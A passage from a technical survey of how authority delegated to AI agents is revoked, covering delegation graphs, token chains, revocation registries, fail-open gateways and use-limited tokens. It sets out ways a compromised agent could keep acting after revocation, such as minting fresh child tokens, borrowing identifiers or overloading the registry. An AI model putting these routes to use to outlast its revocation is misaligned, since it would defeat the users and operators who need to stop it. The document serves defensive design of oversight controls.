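The backslash means "minus". The agents that should lose authority are those that had a path before the revocation and have none after it, because all their paths used the revoked edge. Software can find them by searching the graph twice, once with the edge and once without it.

| Revoked delegation | Who should lose authority | Who loses it if everything below is revoked |
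|---|---|---|
| A to C | Nobody | C and D |
| Root to A | A | A, C and D |
| C to D | D | D |
| A to C and B to C together | C and D | C and D |

Liu, Yu and Jiang call the method in the last column a tree cascade. It revokes the agent at the end of the withdrawn edge and every agent below it. When A withdraws its delegation to C, the tree cascade stops C and D even though B still needs them. This over-revocation disrupts legitimate work.

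Under-revocation is a security failure that leaves authority in place when it should have been removed. It happens easily when a chain of delegation crosses organisations. Suppose the root delegates to A, A to C, and C to D, with A and C at one company and D at another. If A withdraws C's authority, D should lose its authority too. But A's company can search only its own records, so it revokes C and misses D.

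The case in the last row of the table, where A and B withdraw their delegations to C at the same moment, is easy to program incorrectly. Software might calculate the effect of each withdrawal separately and combine the results. Either withdrawal alone disables nobody, because the other delegation remains, so the combined result is that nobody loses authority, even though C and D have no path left. The software has to remove both edges before it searches for remaining paths.

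In a test of 39,991 simultaneous revocations on randomly generated graphs, adding up the results for each revocation missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. The graphs were artificial, so this isn't an estimate of how often such misses would happen in practice. They would tend to happen during an incident, when somebody is revoking many things at once.

An outside service may not have the whole graph, so Liu, Yu and Jiang also define a proof that the service can check. The proof lists the agents that lose authority and the agents that keep it, with an intact signed path for each agent that keeps it. Together the two lists must match a signed roster of every agent that had authority. A dishonest sender might still try to disable C by omitting B's delegation to it. To prevent this, C's organisation signs a complete list of the delegations C has accepted, and the check fails if the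 proof leaves one out.

### The evidence from replayed workflows

Liu, Yu and Jiang tested their method on workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building systems of agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, producing 500 traces (records of which agent called which). In 13 combinations, at least one agent had more than one parent. In 8 combinations, the sharing of agents between parents crossed organisational boundaries.

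They then replayed the traces and withdrew delegations one at a time. In 320 cases, the affected agent had another parent and should have kept working. The tree cascade revoked it in every case and VERA in none. Across all 1,960 withdrawals, the tree cascade was correct in 35.7% and a cascade confined to one organisation in 49.0%. The confined cascade failed in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another organisation.

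VERA's perfect score isn't very informative by itself, because VERA's rule also defines the right answer. The other methods' failures are more informative, but they depend on workflows the researchers designed. The 20 repeats of each cell are deterministic, so the sample for any claim about agent systems is 25, not 500. The 320 cases probably amount to 16 distinct ones. The replays also can't establish how often real users would withdraw one delegation to a shared agent, because nobody in these workflows had a reason to revoke anything.

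For evidence from outside their own workflows, Liu, Yu and Jiang examined the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. They extracted 47 graphs, and 31 contained a step with more than one parent. This suggests that sharing is common. However, the graphs show the order of the steps, and a step doesn't necessarily authorise the one that follows it. Most of the graphs also contained loops, so the researchers could test revocation on only 18.

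### Whether token chains have the same problem

VERA assumes that authority belongs to the agent, so C is either authorised or not. In a chain of signed tokens, authority belongs to the token, which avoids much of the problem. C has one token from A and another from B. When A's delegation ends, C loses the first token and keeps the second. Each token has exactly one parent, so the tokens form a tree even when the agents don't, and cascading a revocation down that tree withdraws the right tokens.

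If C made D's token from the one it got from A, D loses its authority until C makes it a new token from B's. Under VERA's rule, D would keep its authority without interruption.

The interruption may be what the user wants. Suppose A is arranging the user's holiday and B is arranging a business trip for the user's employer. When the user cancels the holiday, D shouldn't continue the holiday paperwork under the employer's authority just because C still works for both. Griffiths and Wade used labels to address the same concern, and compared labelled grants to capabilities, an older kind of token in which each copy has a single source. *Agent-ZTA* likewise ties every request to one path and doesn't combine permissions from several.

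Revoking authority from a single source therefore seems the better default when an agent serves several principals or tasks. VERA's definition is more useful when the authority belongs to the agent itself, as with an account or an API key. It is also relevant if somebody responds to A's withdrawal by revoking C's key, which would invalidate both of C's tokens, including the one B still relies on.

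### Unequal grants

VERA's formula identifies which agents lose authority, but an agent may lose only part of its authority. Suppose A lets agent C pay AirOne up to $500, and B lets C pay HotelPlus up to $300. If A withdraws its permission, C still has a valid path through B, but it should no longer be able to pay AirOne.

Griffiths and Wade treated each right separately. In one of their examples, A grants X the rights to read, insert and update, and B grants X the rights to read and update. When A revokes insert and update, X keeps read from both A and B, and update from B. VERA can do the same with a separate graph for each permission.

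C's total authority is the set of calls that at least one of its remaining tokens permits. After A withdraws its grant, C can still pay HotelPlus up to $300. A platform has to combine the permitted calls, not the separate limits. If it merged the two grants into "up to $500" and "AirOne or HotelPlus", C could pay HotelPlus $500, which neither parent had allowed. The platform also couldn't tell which limits to remove when A withdrew.

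Working right by right is easy when there are only a few rights, such as read and delete, but harder with amounts of money. Suppose A and B both let C pay AirOne, A up to $500 and B up to $300, and C has let D pay up to $400. Once A withdraws, B's grant still supports $300 of D's $400 limit. D should therefore be able to pay up to $300, but no existing token gives D that limit.

### When both parents must agree

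Some tasks need more than one approval. For example, the user might want C to pay only if both the booking agent A and a budget agent B have authorised the payment. Liu, Yu and Jiang acknowledge that their formula doesn't cover this policy. If A withdraws its approval, C still has a path through B, so the formula leaves C active even though the policy requires it to stop.

The idea still works if "has a path from the root" becomes "satisfies the policy", so that a revocation disables every agent that satisfied the policy before it and doesn't afterward. When every agent needs the approval of all its parents, losing any one parent disables the agent and everything below it. The tree cascade, which was too broad under VERA's policy, disables exactly the right agents under this one.

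The system must record that C needs two approvals, or specifically A's and B's. Without that record, if the system deletes A's delegation and then checks whether all of C's remaining parents agree, only B is left and C passes.

### Reducing authority instead of revoking it

Users often want to reduce an agent's authority without ending it. Suppose B has a token to spend up to $500, and at 10:25 the user decides that $300 is enough. The user can't lower the limit in the existing token, because a signed token can't be edited.

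A can issue B a new token with the lower limit and revoke the old one. If A revokes the old token first, B can't work until the new one arrives. If A issues the new one first, B can use either for a short time. Revoking the old token also disables any tokens B has made from it for other agents, so B has to make them again. Remaking them is manageable for three agents but could be disruptive for a hundred.

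The alternative is to leave the token alone and have the enforcement point apply a stricter policy when an agent uses it. *Agent-ZTA*, by two researchers at the Islamic University of Madinah, proposes a detailed version of this. It distinguishes the authority an agent received, D, from the authority it can currently exercise, E, and requires that:

E ⊆ D

The enforcement system calculates E for each request by starting with D and removing whatever the current policy forbids, given reports about the security of the agents in the chain. In the preprint's main example, C has permission to read and write a resource. A monitoring system then reports that A's security has deteriorated. Under the policy, A's condition affects writing but not reading, so C can still read the resource but can no longer write to it. C's token stays the same, and C can write again if A recovers.

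Reports can also affect agents higher in the chain. If C reads a malicious document, the system can restrict only the part of B's work that depends on C. In jail mode, the preprint's most severe setting, C's whole branch might be able to read diagnostic files but not write, publish or delegate. If a report that the policy requires is missing or outdated, the system refuses the action.

This approach is better than reissuing tokens when the restriction is temporary or the problem is elsewhere in the chain. It can also handle the leftover limit from the previous example by refusing any payment by D above $300. But it can only reduce authority, so if the user wants to raise B's limit to $600, A has to issue a new token.

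*Agent-ZTA* contains no implementation or measurements, and its examples are calculations from policies that the researchers chose. Someone else has to detect that A is compromised and decide which actions that should affect. The researchers concede that a conventional policy engine could make the same decisions if it received the same information about the chain. An enforcement point can check a chain offline using the token alone, but it needs more than the token to apply current policy. For example, AirOne has to receive the new $300 limit before B tries to spend $500.

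## Revocation registries and how enforcement points consult them

A revocation has no effect until it reaches the enforcement point. Suppose the user decides at 10:25 to stop B. B's token runs until 10:50 and its signature stays valid, so AirOne will accept it unless somebody has recorded the withdrawal in a revocation registry and AirOne has read the record. Most registry designs predate AI agents. They differ mainly in who contacts whom, and all of them become harder to use when agents create tokens without involving the issuer.

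### Telling the issuer and asking the issuer

The oldest of these standards, OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation (RFC 7009, from 2013), lets a client revoke a token by sending it to the issuer. The issuer confirms that it gave the token to that client, invalidates the token and reports success. It also reports success for a token it doesn't recognise, since that token already doesn't work.

RFC 7009 revocation suits an honest client that has finished its work. It works poorly in the 10:25 case because the issuer accepts the request only from the client that received the token, so B would have to request the revocation of its own token. The standard also defines no message to AirOne. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* that RFC 7009 already acknowledges the resulting delay, during which a revocation has reached some servers but not others.

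OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection (RFC 7662, 2015) defines how AirOne can check whether a token is still valid. When B asks to pay, AirOne sends B's token to the issuer, which replies with an "active" field set to true or false. AirOne has to authenticate first, so that strangers can't use the service to test guessed tokens. Checking each payment this way gives AirOne the most current answer of any design here, but it requires a call to the issuer every time and lets the issuer see where the user is spending money. AirOne can reuse a reply for a few minutes to save calls, but it may then miss a revocation.

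### Downloadable lists

A status list lets AirOne check many tokens with one download. The IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)* works as follows:

1. The issuer gives each new token a position in a list, and writes the position and the list's web address into the token before signing it.
2. The issuer keeps one, two, four or eight bits for each position. With one bit, 0 means valid and 1 means invalid. Two bits leave room for a third status, suspended.
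3. The issuer compresses the list, signs it and publishes it, with a time limit on how long anyone may rely on a copy.
4. AirOne downloads the list, verifies the signature and reads the bits at the token's position.

A list for one million tokens at one bit each takes 125 kB (1,000,000 / 8 bytes) before compression. Using two bits per token doubles that to 250 kB. If AirOne downloaded the uncompressed one-bit list every five minutes, it would use 36 MB a day, which is little for a company, but the total becomes large if AirOne accepts tokens from thousands of issuers. Compression makes the list much smaller when revocations are rare. If 1% of the million tokens are invalid and scattered at random, no method can shrink the list below about 10 kB on average, and ordinary compression gets reasonably close.

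The IETF's steering group approved the specification on 4 June 2026. A week later, its editors paused publication to wait for input from the authors, and Asor's September draft still cites it as work in progress. According to the IETF's approval text, at least six implementations exist and the European Union's digital identity wallet depends on the specification. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a similar design, Bitstring Status List, for Verifiable Credentials.

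### Pushed events

The issuer can also notify AirOne directly. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one organisation sends signed security events to subscribers. A subscriber can receive each event as it is sent or poll for waiting events. A companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines the events, such as the end of a login session.

These events describe users and sessions, so somebody has to work out which delegation each one affects. Liu, Yu and Zhang had to write their own software to withdraw an agent's delegation in response to a logout event. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reviews the existing resources for securing agents and sets an agenda for the remaining identity and authorization problems.

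*Global Token Revocation*, an individual Internet-Draft, defines a request in the opposite direction, in which a security tool or an outside identity provider tells an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user log in again. That is a sensible response to a stolen account, but it would be excessive at 10:25 because it would also stop A and every other agent the user has at that issuer.

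| Design | How AirOne learns of a withdrawal | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 7009 | It doesn't; the request reaches only the issuer | Published standard, 2013 |
| RFC 7662 | It asks the issuer about each token | Published standard, 2015 |
| Token Status List | It downloads a list | Approved June 2026, awaiting publication |
| Bitstring Status List | It downloads a list | W3C standard, 2025 |
| Shared Signals | It receives or collects an event | Final OpenID specification, 2025 |
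| Global Token Revocation | It doesn't; the request reaches only the issuer | Individual draft, version 06 |

### Tokens the issuer has never seen

All of these designs assume that the issuer knows which tokens exist. When agents extend a chain offline, the issuer knows only about the root token. B's and C's tokens therefore have no position in its list, and it can't answer queries about them.

Niyikiza leaves the revocation of individual tokens out of the draft for this reason. He describes the loss of fine-grained revocation as an inherent trade-off for being able to check chains while the issuer is unavailable, and recommends short token lifetimes instead. If somebody steals the issuer's signing key, the remedy is to replace the key and reissue every root token.

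The trade-off seems less absolute than the draft suggests, because the issuer doesn't have to know about a token until somebody wants to revoke it. At 10:25, A can hash B's token, which it created, and send the hash to the registry. AirOne then looks up every token in each chain it receives. Because one revoked token invalidates the whole chain, this entry stops B and every agent below B, even if neither A nor the registry knows which agents those are. Niyikiza outlines the same idea for a possible companion document, in which the services that accept a chain would enforce the revocation without the issuer tracking derived tokens.

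Listing an ancestor works only if the chain format meets some conditions:

- **AirOne must see every ancestor.** Niyikiza's and Asor's full chains meet this condition. After a token exchange, only the issuer can connect C's token to B's.
- **Each token needs an identifier that nobody can borrow.** In Niyikiza's draft, the agent that makes a token also chooses its identifier. A malicious agent could copy the identifier of somebody else's token, so that revoking the one also stops the other. A hash of the signed contents prevents this, and child tokens already contain their parent's hash.
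- **AirOne must know which registry to consult.** The issuer can write the address into the root token, where no later agent can change it.
- **The registry must accept tokens that have no position.** A list of bits can't do this, so the registry has to store the hashes themselves. At 32 bytes per hash, 10,000 revocations take 320 kB, compared with 125 kB for a bit list covering a million tokens.

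Asor uses status lists instead. Each token in a chain may refer to a position in a list. AirOne checks every reference against its stored copies of the lists and refuses the chain if any token is revoked. The draft also lets AirOne treat a revoked token's descendants as revoked, but this makes no difference when C presents a full chain, since AirOne will find B's revoked token in it anyway.

Asor doesn't explain where an offline agent gets a position for the token it makes. The issuer could give A a batch of unused positions in advance, or A could publish its own list. But if agents can publish their own lists, B could write the address of its own server into C's token. AirOne would then contact that server whenever C pays, so B would learn when C's token is in use and could delay payments by responding slowly. AirOne should probably fetch only lists that the issuer has approved. The references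 are also optional. If A gives B a token without one, A has nothing to mark at 10:25, and only the user can stop B, by revoking the root token, which also revokes A.

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), an individual draft from July, avoids the difficulty by keeping a server in the path of every action. The server creates each delegation, stores the user's real credentials and calls AirOne on the agent's behalf. The draft requires it to stop a revoked token within one second and all the token's descendants within five, but reports no measurements. The extra four seconds seem avoidable, because a server that already handles every request could check C's ancestors each time. If the server fails, every agent that depends on it stops. The draft also describes a planned version in which agents take tokens directly to services like AirOne,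 so revocations would again have to reach those services.

Another approach is to disable the agent's key. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a program that keeps an agent's keys in secure hardware and signs requests for it. The program subscribes to Shared Signals and destroys the keys when the identity provider revokes access. B could then no longer prove possession of its token, even at a service that never consults a registry. The design has no full implementation. With offline chains, it also wouldn't stop C, because C has its own key and B's earlier signature remains valid.

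### Refusing or permitting when the registry is unreachable

AirOne will sometimes have no current copy of the list. If it refuses all agents until it gets one (failing closed), a registry outage stops legitimate work everywhere at once, and anyone who can overload the registry can cause an outage. If it permits them (failing open), a revoked agent can keep working for as long as the registry is down, and an attacker who controls B has a reason to bring the registry down.

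Saavedra Martinez chooses to fail closed and concedes that this makes the system less available during partial outages. Under the proposal, a policy can grant a limited grace period, but only for parts of the check it marks as non-critical. Asor's verification steps don't specify what AirOne should do without a usable list.

The right choice depends on the action. AirOne could answer a flight search using an hour-old list but require a recent one before charging $420. It could also hold the payment for a minute and retry the check, a delay that an agent will tolerate better than a person at a checkout. For payments, failing closed after a short grace period seems the better default. Revocation matters most when somebody is abusing a token, and that person is also the most likely to interfere with the revocation check.

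A related disagreement arose while the IETF reviewed Token Status List. An earlier version recommended, but didn't require, rejecting a token whose position lies beyond the end of the list. Orie Steele, an area director, objected in January 2026 and asked what it could mean to accept a token whose status can't be determined. He withdrew the objection after the text was revised.

### Who may write to the registry

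The simplest rule is that only the issuer can write to the registry. AirOne then has only one signature to check, and it is clear who is responsible for a mistaken entry. But A has to persuade the issuer to list B's token, and nobody can revoke anything while the issuer is offline.

Alternatively, A can sign a revocation of B's token with its own key. AirOne can verify the revocation without the issuer, because C's chain already contains A's public key and shows that A made B's token. The registry needs no authority of its own because it only passes on signed statements, but it does need some protection against people who fill it with worthless entries. It could require the relevant chain with each statement and check it, but the registry's operator would then see the user's $800 limit and the other details in the chain.

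Sharing a registry between organisations is harder. AirOne, RailCo and HotelPlus could all download one common list, which would use few resources and keep their records consistent. But whoever runs that list could disable any user's agents, so the members would need rules for correcting false entries and for deciding who pays when one ruins a trip. If each issuer keeps its own registry, AirOne has to fetch more lists, but a faulty registry affects only that issuer's users. Separate registries seem the safer starting point for companies that don't already trust one another, and somebody could later combine them into a single download.

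### What a lookup reveals

With introspection, the issuer sees which services receive the user's token and when. A status list reveals less, because AirOne downloads the entries for many tokens together and the issuer can't tell which one it needed. This protection depends on the list's size, since every download of a list made for one user relates to that user. W3C's design therefore requires each list to have at least 131,072 positions.

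AirOne and HotelPlus could also compare list positions and discover that they dealt with the same token holder. The IETF draft recommends single-use tokens, which make this harder, but they help little in Niyikiza's design because the chain already shows both companies the same keys. After a sale, AirOne could keep checking the position it saw and learn if the user cancels the rest of the trip.

Steele also wanted the specification to forbid making network requests once a token has failed another check, because the request can leak information. AirOne should therefore verify the signatures before it follows any address in a chain.

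### Old lists and missing entries

A valid signature doesn't prove that a list is current. Suppose the issuer published a list at 10:00 and a new one at 10:26 that includes B. Somebody who controls AirOne's connection could keep sending it the 10:00 list, whose signature would still be valid. AirOne can detect this rollback if it stores the highest version number it has seen and rejects any list with a lower one. A newly installed payment server has no stored version number, so it has to rely on the list's expiry time.

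Omission is harder to detect. A dishonest operator could show the user a list that includes B and send AirOne one that doesn't, both correctly signed. One remedy is an append-only log, in which the operator can add entries but can't remove them without changing a published fingerprint of the whole log. AirOne and the user will notice that they received different logs only if they compare fingerprints, and only afterwards. With pushed events, AirOne can't tell whether silence means that nobody has revoked anything or that the connection has failed. Regular test messages show whether the connection is working.

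A blockchain can provide such a log without relying on a single operator, and Saavedra Martinez's January 2026 proposal includes one as an option. Before accepting a delegation chain, the verifier computes a fingerprint of the chain and looks for it on the ledger. It refuses the chain if the record is missing, expired or marked as revoked. Only fingerprints go on the ledger, so the public can't read the delegations.

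The tests used a file on the same computer in place of a blockchain ledger. The 455 requests that required a ledger check took 77.8 ms on average, compared with 53.3 ms for 459 that didn't. The 24.5 ms difference reflects a local lookup and excludes the time, fees and confirmation delays of writing to a real ledger. Requests with a ledger check, chains with two delegations and chains with three also have the same median and 95th percentile, to the hundredth of a millisecond. Because these are different groupings of the requests, the match suggests an error in the figures.

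Requiring a ledger record for every chain would solve the problem of unknown tokens but would rule out offline delegation, since B would have to write to the ledger before C could act. Each record covers a whole chain, so revoking A's token might mean marking every chain that passes through A, unless verifiers also look up the shorter chains inside each one. A ledger makes it harder to hide or reverse a revocation, but it doesn't establish who may revoke B or ensure that AirOne reads the latest entry. Saavedra Martinez began with the blockchain as the main idea but concluded that keeping it optional was more prudent. That seems right, and an append-only log run by a few known organisations would probably provide most of the benefit.

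### The precedent of web certificates

Web browsers have faced a similar problem for decades. A certificate is a signed statement that links a website's name to a public key, and the authority that signed it may need to revoke it, for example if the matching private key is stolen. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asked the authority whether the certificate had been revoked while connecting to the site.

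Browsers usually connected anyway when the check got no answer. Otherwise, an outage at an authority would have cut people off from working websites, and people on hotel networks often couldn't reach the authority until they had logged in. But an attacker who could impersonate a website on someone's network could usually block the OCSP request too. In 2012, Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, and Chrome stopped making most of them.

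Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025 and now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead. The main reason was privacy, since each request revealed to the authority which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting. The service was also expensive to run, receiving about 340 billion requests a month at its peak.

Compressed lists made it practical to check those revocations locally. Firefox uses CRLite, which packs the status of publicly logged certificates into downloads that average about 300 kB a day. The browser looks up each certificate locally, so the check doesn't reveal which site the user visits, and an attacker can't defeat it by blocking a request. An attacker who blocks the updates can still leave the browser with old data.

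The lesson for agents is that a list AirOne already has is better than a question it must ask during a payment. Other parts of the analogy are weaker:

- CRLite's compression depends on public logs of the certificates in use, because its builders have to know which valid certificates to avoid flagging by mistake. Nobody has such a log of tokens that agents make offline.
- A few browser companies can deliver a list to billions of people. No equivalent company controls all the services that an agent might use.
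- A browser protects the person using it. AirOne would be checking on behalf of the user, and it earns money when it accepts B's payment, so contracts or liability rules may have to give it a reason to check.
- The attacker in the OCSP case often sits between the browser and the authority. A misbehaving agent usually has no control over the connection between AirOne and the registry, which makes failing closed less risky for AirOne than it was for browsers.

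### Acknowledged but not enforced

Even a well-delivered revocation can fail inside the company that receives it. AirOne may have one server that receives revocations and many gateways that decide whether to allow actions. Liu, Yu and Zhang, in a paper for a November 2026 conference, separate the steps that people tend to report together as "revoked":

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
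| C1 | The issuer has queued a message about it |
| C2 | The receiving server has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | That server has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the delegation and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No gateway has let a prohibited action take effect during a set period |

They count a revocation as complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold, because two systems can look identical through C3 even if every gateway in one has the update and a gateway in the other doesn't. A rule that looks only at the first four stages can't tell these systems apart.

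The main experiment used 16 cloud machines, including two receiving servers and eight gateways, four for each receiver. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent both receivers a signed revocation through its experimental support for Shared Signals. The researchers then blocked the connection from the second receiver to its gateways and left everything else working. After each revocation, they attempted 225 actions that wrote files or database records.

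When delivery worked, the gateways refused all 225 actions. When the researchers blocked the connection, the second receiver still acknowledged and stored the message, but its four gateways allowed 112 of the actions (49.8%), and all 112 took effect. After the connection was restored, the gateways allowed none. The results were the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on newly built machines.

The 49.8% follows from the set-up, because the researchers had assigned 112 of the 225 actions to those four gateways in advance. It doesn't estimate how often revocations fail, and the repetitions mainly show that the equipment behaved consistently. The more useful finding is that every signal available to the sender indicated success. The gateways also failed open, meaning they kept using their old information after losing contact. A gateway that refused actions after missing a few updates would have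 prevented the damage, but it would also have stopped legitimate agents.

A second experiment used a live agent running GPT-4.1-mini, with the revocation sent after the agent's first tool call. It covered ten tasks, each run twice under each condition.

| Condition | Later calls attempted | Calls allowed | Changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation reached the gateway | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Receiver stored it, gateway didn't get it | 344 | 344 | 145 |

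The gateway's refusals also led the agent to make far fewer attempts. The agent wasn't very capable and completed its task in only 4 of the experiment's 60 runs. A better agent might have achieved more with its 344 calls.

Adding another delivery route doesn't necessarily close the gap. Once a receiver acknowledges a pushed event, Keycloak treats it as delivered, so the receiver can't recover it later by polling. Liu, Yu and Zhang also modelled 1,000 gateways under a dishonest operator who withheld updates from some of them. With 20% of updates withheld, gateways that polled a log let through an average of 50.5 unauthorised calls each, compared with 0.9 for gateways that received pushed events and had an independent repair route. With 50% withheld, the combination of push and repair let through only 1.7 calls per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway. That exceeded the limit of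 8.1 they had set beforehand, so they report it as a failure of the method.

A company can apply this standard to its own gateways because it can list them all and collect a receipt from each. The user who revokes B at 10:25 usually can't, because B's token is valid at both AirOne and RailCo, and neither company currently has to tell the user whether all its payment servers have stopped accepting it.

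## How much an agent can do before a revocation takes effect

Suppose the user decides at 10:25 to stop B, and AirOne first refuses B at 10:27. If B calls AirOne once a minute, it could make two more calls in that time, but at 100 calls a second it could make 12,000. The number of actions an agent can complete between the decision to revoke and the first refusal is therefore a better measure of exposure than the number of minutes.

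*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), a preprint, derives an upper limit on how much an agent can do before a revocation takes effect, for each of four ways of ending its access. Parakhin is a data engineer at Okta, which sells identity services. The model is based on computer processors, whose cores keep local copies of memory and must detect when another core has changed the original. Similarly, a token is a copy of a permission that may have changed since the issuer signed the token.

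### Four upper limits

In these formulas, v is the number of actions an agent takes per unit of time. The last two columns assume a network delay of two seconds, a check every minute, a five-minute lifetime and 50 uses.

| How the agent's access ends | Upper limit on actions | At 4 actions a second | At 100 actions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer pushes out the revocation | v × network delay | 8 | 200 |
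| Somebody checks the token's status at intervals | v × (network delay + check interval) | 248 | 6,200 |
| The token expires | v × lifetime | 1,200 | 30,000 |
| The agent has to renew the token after n uses | n | 50 | 50 |

The first three rows give the worst case as a length of time. With periodic checks, the worst case is a revocation just after a check, which leaves the agent a whole interval plus the time the next answer takes to arrive. With expiry alone, it is a revocation just after the issuer created the token.

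Suppose the token is instead limited to n uses, and the agent has used it k times when the user withdraws the authority. The agent can use it n − k more times, after which it must ask the issuer for a new token, and the issuer refuses. A faster agent reaches the refusal sooner but gets no more uses.

With these settings, a limit of 50 uses stops an agent sooner than a pushed revocation only if the agent takes more than 25 actions a second. An agent that acts once every ten minutes would take more than eight hours to reach the limit. A token should therefore have both a use limit and an expiry time, so that it stops working when the agent reaches either one.

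The "network delay" in the first row is the full time between the issuer recording a revocation and the enforcement point refusing a request, which can be much longer than the time needed to send a message. Continuous access evaluation, a feature of Microsoft's Entra identity service, notifies some applications when a user loses access. Microsoft warned in its 2025 documentation that this could take up to 15 minutes, long enough for 3,600 actions at four a second. The feature also allows tokens to last up to 28 hours, because the application no longer relies on expiry to detect a change. If the notification never arrives, as in the blocked-connection experiment by Liu, Yu and Zhang, access ends only when the token expires, and a 28-hour token could permit about 400,000 actions at the same rate.

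### What the simulation adds

Parakhin tested the formulas in 120 simulation runs, one for each combination of three scenarios, four methods and ten random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices so that anyone can repeat a run). The simulation measures time in ticks, which have no fixed length.

The main scenario has one agent that updates sales records at 100 actions per tick. The issuer revokes its authority at tick 0.

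| Method | Setting | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed revocation | Delay of 5 ticks | 500 |
| Periodic check | Every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Expiry | Lifetime of 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Limited uses | 50 uses | 50 |

All ten seeds gave the same numbers because nothing in this scenario is random. The simulation does the same multiplication as the formulas, so the exact match that Parakhin treats as confirmation is not independent evidence for them. The figure of 50 follows from the design, since a correctly programmed limit of 50 uses can't permit a 51st. The figure of 2,400 assumes a network delay of one tick, but the scenario specifies five, which would give 2,800.

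Parakhin calls the 120-fold gap between 6,000 and 50 the central result, but its size depends entirely on the chosen settings. With a limit of 500 uses instead of 50, the gap would be 12-fold and the limit would do no better than a pushed revocation.

The other two scenarios include some randomness, and the ranking of the methods changes.

| Average number of unauthorised actions | Pushed | Periodic check | Expiry | Limited uses |
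|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agents in a three-level chain | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| An agent that suddenly speeds up | 108.0 | 10.8 | 2,950.8 | 16.0 |

In the payment scenario, each agent had a 50% chance of acting in any tick. At that rate, a limit of 60 uses hardly constrained the agents and did worse than a pushed revocation. Expiry did fairly well because the 120-tick tokens had only 20 ticks left when the issuer revoked them at tick 100.

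In the last scenario, an agent jumps to 12 actions per tick, and monitoring software detects this and revokes its access. The periodic check did best because one happened to fall about two ticks after the revocation, while the pushed message had a ten-tick delay. The expiring tokens lasted 3,000 ticks, but the simulation stopped at tick 300, so the figure of 2,950.8 for expiry counts only what the agent did before then. The 184-fold advantage that Parakhin reports for limited uses therefore depends partly on when the simulation stopped.

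Parakhin's results come from a simulation with at most ten agents per scenario, not from deployed agents or a real network. The paper recommends against giving tokens limited only by time to agents that take more than about ten actions a second. That may be a sensible rule of thumb, but the simulation can't support a threshold in actions per second, because its ticks could represent any length of time.

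The formulas are still useful for choosing settings. With 50 uses per token, 2% of actions require a renewal, and with ten uses, 10% do. Parakhin estimates that below about five uses, the overhead approaches that of contacting everyone immediately.

### Who keeps the count

In the simulation's published algorithm, each agent keeps a count of its remaining uses and asks for a renewal when the count reaches zero. An agent under an attacker's control would not ask, so AirOne has to keep the count instead. If the token also works at RailCo, AirOne has to share the count with RailCo, as it would a running total of spending.

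The limit also applies to each capability separately. If A has 20 descendants with 50 uses each, they can perform 1,000 actions after a revocation. A depth limit of two could allow 110 agents, which would have 5,500 uses between them. Zhu and Wang found the same problem with budgets when an agent copies itself. Time-based limits also grow with the number of agents, since v has to be their combined rate. Twenty agents performing 100 actions each per tick could perform 10,000 actions during a five-tick delay.

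Offline delegation makes the problem worse. Even with one use left, B can create a child token with a fresh count of 50, and then another. Requiring the child's count to be no higher than the parent's doesn't prevent this, because B can create any number of children. AirOne can prevent it by counting each action against every token in the chain it receives, so that all of A's descendants share A's 50 uses. This works well at one company, but a limit across several companies needs a shared counter, which rules out offline checks.

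Limiting the number of actions also doesn't limit the harm, because an attacker could choose the most damaging actions available, as Parakhin concedes. Fifty payments of $420 come to $21,000, so C's payment token should allow only one use.

### Ending access by declining to renew

A user can also revoke authority without announcing anything. If the issuer gives A short-lived root tokens and stops renewing them, A's access ends when the current token expires. B and C lose access by then too, because no child token may expire later than its parent. The whole tree expires within one root token lifetime of the last renewal, however many agents it contains.

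Without the rule on expiry, the delays could add up. B could get a full five-minute token just before A's expired, and C could get one just before B's expired. C would then keep working for almost 15 minutes after A's last renewal.

Shorter token lifetimes reduce how much an agent can do after its authority is revoked, but they increase the load on the issuer. The comparison below assumes that agents renew each token exactly when it expires.

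| | Five-minute root tokens | One-hour root tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait after a withdrawal | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| Average wait, if withdrawals come at random times | 2.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Most actions during that time, at 4 a second | 1,200 | 14,400 |
| Renewals per root token per day | 288 | 24 |
| Renewals per second for a million active root tokens | 3,333 | 278 |
| Agents that lose access in a six-minute issuer outage | All of them | About one in ten |

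Agents can renew a little early to survive brief outages, at the cost of more renewals.

Each new root token also makes the old child tokens useless. In Niyikiza's design, B's token contains a hash of A's, so after every renewal A has to make a new token for B, and B has to make one for C. The agents sign these tokens themselves, so the issuer's load doesn't depend on the size of the tree. With token exchange, the issuer signs every token, so a million trips with three agents each would require it to sign 10,000 tokens a second at a five-minute lifetime.

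*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (proposed in September 2026) also treats a failed renewal as the sign of a revocation. This lets somebody cut off any branch of the delegation tree, but according to the proposal, the delay before a revocation takes effect depends on the tree's depth, presumably because each renewal has to wait for the one above it.

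Users have less choice over which agent to stop when they revoke by declining to renew tokens than when they use a registry. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A can let B's token expire and keep working itself, but the user can't stop only C unless B cooperates. If an attacker controls B, B can keep issuing tokens to C until B's own token expires.

### Heartbeats

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, reduces the wait to well under a minute without making anybody sign thousands of new tokens. The work is a preprint by an employee of SentinelOne, a security company. A parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds, and sends it to all its children. When a child asks a service to do something:

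1. The service sends the child a random number.
2. The child signs that number together with the parent's latest heartbeat.
3. The service verifies both signatures and confirms that the child's credential is tied to that parent.
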